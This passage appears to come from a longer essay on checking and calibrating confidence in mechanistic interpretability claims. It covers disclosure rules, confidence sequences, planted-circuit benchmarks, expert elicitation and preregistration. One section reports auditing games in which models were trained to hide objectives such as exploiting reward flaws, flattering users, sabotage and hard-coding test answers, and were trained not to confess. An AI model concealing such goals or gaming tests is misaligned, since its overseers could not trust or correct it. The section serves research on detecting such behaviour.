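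Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people from outside the company look for flaws in the argument, and that executives, who may have little technical background, be shown the remaining doubts visually. Safety standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. No such standard existed for frontier AI when Barrett and colleagues wrote, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

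## Practices for stating and checking confidence

Weather forecasters learn how far to trust their own probabilities because they soon find out whether they were right. Interpretability researchers would have to arrange such feedback themselves, by stating claims precisely enough to be proven wrong and making sure someone tests them. They have built several parts of a system for this, but there is little evidence yet that any of them improves calibration.

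### Saying exactly what a claim means

A circuit claim can depend on choices that its author never mentions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) identified seven such choices in analysing the indirect object identification task, using only options from published code. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of these options on GPT-2 small, and 7,561 produced a claim. A fixed procedure turned each of the resulting circuits into a statement for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the most common one made up only 41.1% of the total. Two experienced analysts might disagree less often than this, because they would probably avoid some of the combinations. But if authors don't list their settings, other researchers can't be sure they are testing the same claim.

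Lin and Liu want authors to disclose their assumptions as well. Their rule has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about associations.
2. Name the method that is supposed to justify a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
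5. Discuss what happens to the conclusion if the main assumptions fail.

Under this rule, Wang and colleagues would have listed the assumption that patching does not activate idle routes, and a reviewer could have asked them to test it. The list could also help authors set their own confidence, because doubts about separate assumptions add up, as they do in a safety case.

Lin and Liu concede that such disclosure has not ended disputes about causes in economics, and that authors might fill the section with boilerplate. Authors could also avoid the rule by dropping causal words, though readers might still draw a causal conclusion. Reviewers may also find the rule hard to enforce. When another person judged from the abstracts whether 30 papers disclosed their assumptions, they agreed with the earlier verdicts barely more than chance would predict (κ = 0.08).

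Authors can also match their evidence to the level of their claim. Joshi and colleagues show how to do this for refusal, and the first two rows below follow their example. The other rows extend it to the remaining levels.

| Claim level | Claim about refusal | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Activations in this layer predict refusal | A probe that works on new prompts | Whether the model uses the information |
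| Effect on tested inputs | Changing them changes how often the model refuses | An intervention on a stated set of prompts | Other prompts and other routes |
| Completeness | The model relies on nothing else to refuse | Ablating everything else, and a search for missing parts | Parts that the search did not find |
| Generality | The same holds for new ways of tricking the model | Tests on tricks that other people choose | Tricks that nobody tried |
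| Uniqueness or meaning | This is the refusal mechanism | Tests for which rival explanations predict different results | Rivals that nobody has thought of |
| Practical use | Editing it prevents misuse better than fine-tuning does | A direct comparison on the same task | Whether the advantage lasts when conditions change |

This kind of grading would show where a claim doesn't match its evidence, but it doesn't give a probability, and neither do Olsson and colleagues' grades for induction heads.

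### Intervals for measured effects

Even a precisely stated effect is usually an average over a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a slightly different average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes how to report this uncertainty. The researcher declares which prompts the claim covers, how to choose the interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score is:

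Recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" on the clean prompt about France and 2 lower on the corrupted prompt about Italy. If patching a set of heads from the clean run into the corrupted one makes the "Paris" logit 3 higher, the recovery is 5/6, or 83%. Asiaee counts recovery below 0 as 0 and recovery above 1 as 1.

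An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Researchers who check the result as they go and stop when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every prompt. The chance that all of these intervals contain the true average is at least 95%, so the researcher can stop at any time.

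Letting the researcher stop at any time widens the margin of error. With a simple formula and 2,000 prompts, the margin is about 3 percentage points if the number of prompts was fixed in advance, but 7 points if the researcher can stop at any time. Another formula, which gives a narrower margin when scores vary little, reduced it to about 0.5 points for circuits on the indirect object identification task. With this formula, Asiaee needed 102 prompts to certify that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, and 357 to certify 95%.

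Asiaee also suggests a way to correct for searching through many components, a concern Casper raises. A researcher who scans 100 heads and reports the best one can keep overall confidence at 95% by requiring 99.95% for each head.

The intervals do not show which mechanism is right, because estimating an effect is different from identifying the mechanism behind it, as Asiaee points out. A circuit of only three name mover heads had an average recovery of 96.4%, almost as high as the 97.2% for 13 heads. A high score is expected because name mover heads write the answer to the output. Copying their activity from a clean run inserts an answer that the rest of the model has already worked out, so the score doesn't explain how the model reached it. Capping the score at 1 also hides cases where a circuit exceeds the full model, which Miller and colleagues had found to be a problem for this task.

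How closely a simplified network matches the original also depends on the interventions used to test it. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by merging 512 hidden units into 256, then swapped some of their values between images. The simplified network gave the same answer as the original 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. An author could therefore get an impressive certificate with accurate figures by declaring only mild interventions.

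### Circuits with known answers

Researchers can check whether a method finds the right mechanism if they build the mechanism themselves. Transformers compiled with Tracr make this possible, but they are unlike ordinary models because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic models with planted circuits. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to particular components, then trained the model so that swapping those components' activity between inputs had the same effect as swapping the results of the corresponding steps. They also penalised the model if swapping activity anywhere else changed its answer. Without this penalty, the planted circuit could pass every test while other components also helped produce the answer.

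The collection has 86 models, including one with a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which removes connections that don't matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, which used circuits people had worked out by hand, was much less conclusive. A faster method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients did poorly, but an improved version was competitive with ACDC.

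The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares methods for finding circuits and methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of a name. Methods that estimate the importance of connections or learn which ones to keep did best at finding circuits. SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for finding variables. The benchmark has a private test set, so developers can't tune their methods to the answers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, with a leaderboard that remains open to new entries.

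Only some of these scores are based on known answers. When a circuit has been planted in a model, the benchmark can check whether a method ranks the circuit's real connections above the others. For ordinary language models, it measures faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, so those scores have all the problems that faithfulness has. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that researchers have no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers.

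Gupta and colleagues found that their models responded to ablations more like normally trained models than Tracr models did. But each of their models does only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The training also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, so the models have less of the redundancy that made the backup heads in GPT-2 small hard to account for.

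### Searching for planted behaviours

Auditing games test the investigator as well as the method. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to find out what it is. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how people reward AI systems and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Later versions used AI agents instead. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They used two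 methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess.

Their investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Another model that wrote texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model that set up prompts for the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
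| Another model that wrote openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| A steering direction meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate on some models and lowered it on others. The rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, but fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. SAE features helped the agent find one model's opposition to AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, up from one, but the best tools that did not use internals succeeded in 15.

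Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right conclusion. One target model had learned to cheat on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

Auditing games could produce good data on calibration, but these results mostly measure detection. The agent submitted ten guesses without ranking them by confidence. If it had given each guess a probability, researchers could have calculated a Brier score.

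A fair test also needs harmless models, since an auditor who reports sabotage every time would catch every saboteur. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. Also, even an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would have a 25% chance of clearing both.

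Success in these games may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave traces that make the model unusually easy to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary greatly with how researchers plant the behaviour.

### Asking experts for probabilities

When no test can settle a question in time, decision-makers have to rely on experts. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains that experts give three points of a probability distribution for each quantity, typically a low, a middle and a high value. Each expert's weight depends on how well these ranges fit the true answers and on how informative the ranges are.

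Suppose three researchers each give 90% ranges for 20 measured effects. The first researcher's ranges contain 18 of the true values, as expected with good calibration. The second's contain only ten. Well-calibrated ranges would do this badly less than once in 100,000 times, so this researcher would get almost no weight. The third answers "between 0% and 100%" every time and is never wrong, but would also get little weight because the ranges are uninformative.

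Researchers have used the method in dozens of professional studies, on subjects such as foodborne disease and rising sea levels. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* describes a check on 62 of these studies, in which other researchers set the weights using some of the test questions, then compared weighted and unweighted averages on the rest. The commentary presents the results as strong support for weighting, but it is a defence of the method.

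In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts study a question alone and give a private estimate with upper and lower bounds. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them, and give a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, tested the protocol on 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences that other teams had already tried to replicate. The 25 participants were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. Their average estimate was on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Discussion improved 254 individual estimates and worsened 121, and it lowered participants' Brier scores by an average of 0.03. The scores ranged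 from 0.127 to 0.251 before discussion and from 0.123 to 0.236 after it.

Experts don't always predict replication well. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study of five findings in preclinical cancer research, in which 73% of the experts' forecasts predicted success but none of the findings replicated. If a group shares a mistaken expectation, discussion won't necessarily correct it.

Reviewers already read papers closely, so conferences could collect estimates from them with little extra work. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by the developers of IDEA, recommends running peer review in a similar way.

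Interpretability researchers could test their calibration on models with planted circuits. Someone who knows the circuit would ask questions such as "Does this head belong to the circuit?" or "How much will accuracy fall if we ablate these two heads?" The researchers would study the model, answer with probabilities or ranges, and get their scores the same day. Earlier work by Wintle and colleagues suggests that Brier scores are unstable with fewer than 20 questions per person, but a collection of 86 models could provide hundreds.

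A good score on small planted circuits may be a poor guide to a researcher's judgement on large models. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes test questions as closely related to the questions that the experts are there to answer. A researcher who has learned from planted circuits to expect a clean, complete explanation may be overconfident about a language model with redundant parts. The researcher could also become well calibrated about how often attention heads belong to planted circuits without getting better at judging whether a real feature's label is accurate.

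Some questions should therefore be about experiments that nobody has yet run on real models. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food to the Burden of Disease Due to Selected Foodborne Hazards* describes the ideal question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but known later. Researchers run ablations every week, so they could ask colleagues to predict the results first.

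### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers can also create a record from their own work by registering predictions before they collect the data. Zhu (2026) did this in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a study of model merging, which combines two specialised versions of a model by adding together the weight changes from their training. Researchers often blame failed merges on interference measured in the merged model's activations. Zhu removed all of this interference from merges that had failed, but this repaired none of them.

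Zhu registered 81 predictions and published the failures with the confidence assigned to each beforehand, so readers don't have to guess it from the wording. Two of the three main predictions failed. A well-calibrated author who gave 90% confidence to each of three independent predictions would see two or more fail only about 3% of the time.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds because an author who misses one can't quietly replace the claim with a weaker version. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) counts predictions as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or intervention used to test it did not work properly, and the researchers never convert these into passes or failures. They also set aside three training runs for a later replication and have not looked at the results. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists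 its unregistered analyses so readers can treat them with more caution.

Preregistration is easier to cheat on in interpretability than in psychology. A psychologist has to recruit participants, but anyone can run an experiment on GPT-2 small in private and then register the result as a prediction. A registration is more convincing if someone else chooses the prompts after it is filed, or if it concerns a model that the researchers can't yet use.

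Adversarial collaboration is another way to keep authors from choosing an easy test. Researchers who disagree design an experiment together and write down beforehand which result would count against each side. In the dispute over the interpretability illusion, Makelov and colleagues thought that halving the right answer's lead was important, while Wu and colleagues emphasised that few answers changed. The result might have settled more if they had agreed on a measure beforehand, but they might not have been able to agree on one, and the losing side can still find a flaw in the test later.

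### Continuous review

A well-designed test is little use to readers who never hear about it. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Michael Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results, criticisms and unfinished experiments. Researchers could debate guidelines on pages that anyone can update. For example, someone might propose that every circuit paper include a particular test, and others could post evidence that the test is misleading.

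The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence and assumptions. If a later study refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. Lan and colleagues suggest using AI agents to trace these dependencies and a form of probabilistic logic to estimate how credible each claim is. People would check the results. To encourage participation, the platform would give public credit for reviews, replications and small corrections.

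The proposal addresses a real problem, but the platform needs users to succeed and has none yet. It could also concentrate attention on famous papers, as re-testing already does. An automatically calculated probability would need the same checks against outcomes as a researcher's own estimate, because a precise number can still be badly calibrated.

### One circuit claim from statement to score

This invented example combines several of these practices. Suppose researchers think nine attention heads account for GPT-2 small's ability to name capitals. On 4 January 2027, they publish the list of heads and register three statements about them.

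All three statements use the same measurement. The re-tester replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over 1,000 listed prompts about different countries, and leaves the MLP layers unchanged. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the circuit and the full model choose the same capital from a fixed list.

| Claim level | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Effect on tested inputs | The score is at least 90% on new prompts with the original phrasing |
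| Generality | The score is at least 90% on five new phrasings chosen by the re-tester |
| Uniqueness | A named search algorithm, run for 100 hours, finds no circuit of nine or fewer heads that shares fewer than five heads with this one and also scores at least 90% with the original phrasing |

An independent team agrees to publish a re-test by 30 June 2027. For the first two statements, the team draws prompts at random and uses a confidence sequence to decide when to stop. If the interval still includes 90% after 5,000 prompts, the team judges by the average. If the full model names fewer than 80% of the capitals correctly, the statement is unscoreable. If the team misses the deadline, the statements remain untested and nobody receives a score.

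The authors submit their probabilities privately. Five outsiders read the paper and follow the IDEA protocol without seeing the authors' numbers. The re-tester then publishes the results.

| Statement | Authors | Outsiders before discussion | Outsiders after discussion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on tested inputs | 95% | 85% | 90% | 1 |
| Generality | 80% | 55% | 50% | 0 |
| Uniqueness | 70% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
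| **Brier score** | **0.378** | **0.162** | **0.117** | |

The authors did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Their mistakes were about generality and uniqueness, so they can see where to lower their confidence next time. But three statements are too few to show that they are generally overconfident. Even if their probabilities had been right and the statements independent, the last two would both have failed 6% of the time.

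Seven papers with three statements each would pass the minimum of 20 questions, but researchers would need more in practice. Statements from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together because they concern the same attention heads and depend on the same experiments.

### Cost, gaming and delay

Wintle and colleagues' participants spent about half an hour on each finding, so five outsiders would need 7.5 hours in total for the three statements. If the re-test takes 10 to 25 hours, as zroe1 estimated for checking a paper, the whole process would take roughly 18 to 33 hours of work. Computing costs would be low for GPT-2 small but much higher for a leading commercial model. An independent team could do the re-test on a commercial model only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals.

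Researchers could save money by collecting probabilities for every paper but re-testing only a random sample. Random selection would also remove the bias from re-testing mainly famous or doubtful claims. If 80 of 100 registered claims were true, the success rate in a random sample of 20 would typically be within about eight percentage points of 80%.

Authors could try to improve their scores by registering easy statements. Comparing their scores with the outsiders' offers some protection, because easy statements would improve the outsiders' scores too. It would be harder to stop authors from making fewer bold claims. A researcher who predicts only that an attention head exists may be perfectly calibrated but contribute very little, so reviewers should not treat a low Brier score as a measure of a paper's value.

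Some outcomes will arrive too late for the people who need them. A re-test on new prompts might take a few weeks, but a claim that a mechanism will appear in future models can't be settled until those models exist. Wang and colleagues published their circuit in 2022, and other researchers were still finding new limits to it in 2024.

A developer deciding whether to release a model would have to use outsiders' current probabilities in a calculation like the one for the silent detector. The outsiders' scores on questions that resolve sooner would give some idea of how far to trust them, provided those questions covered similar models and the same level of claim.
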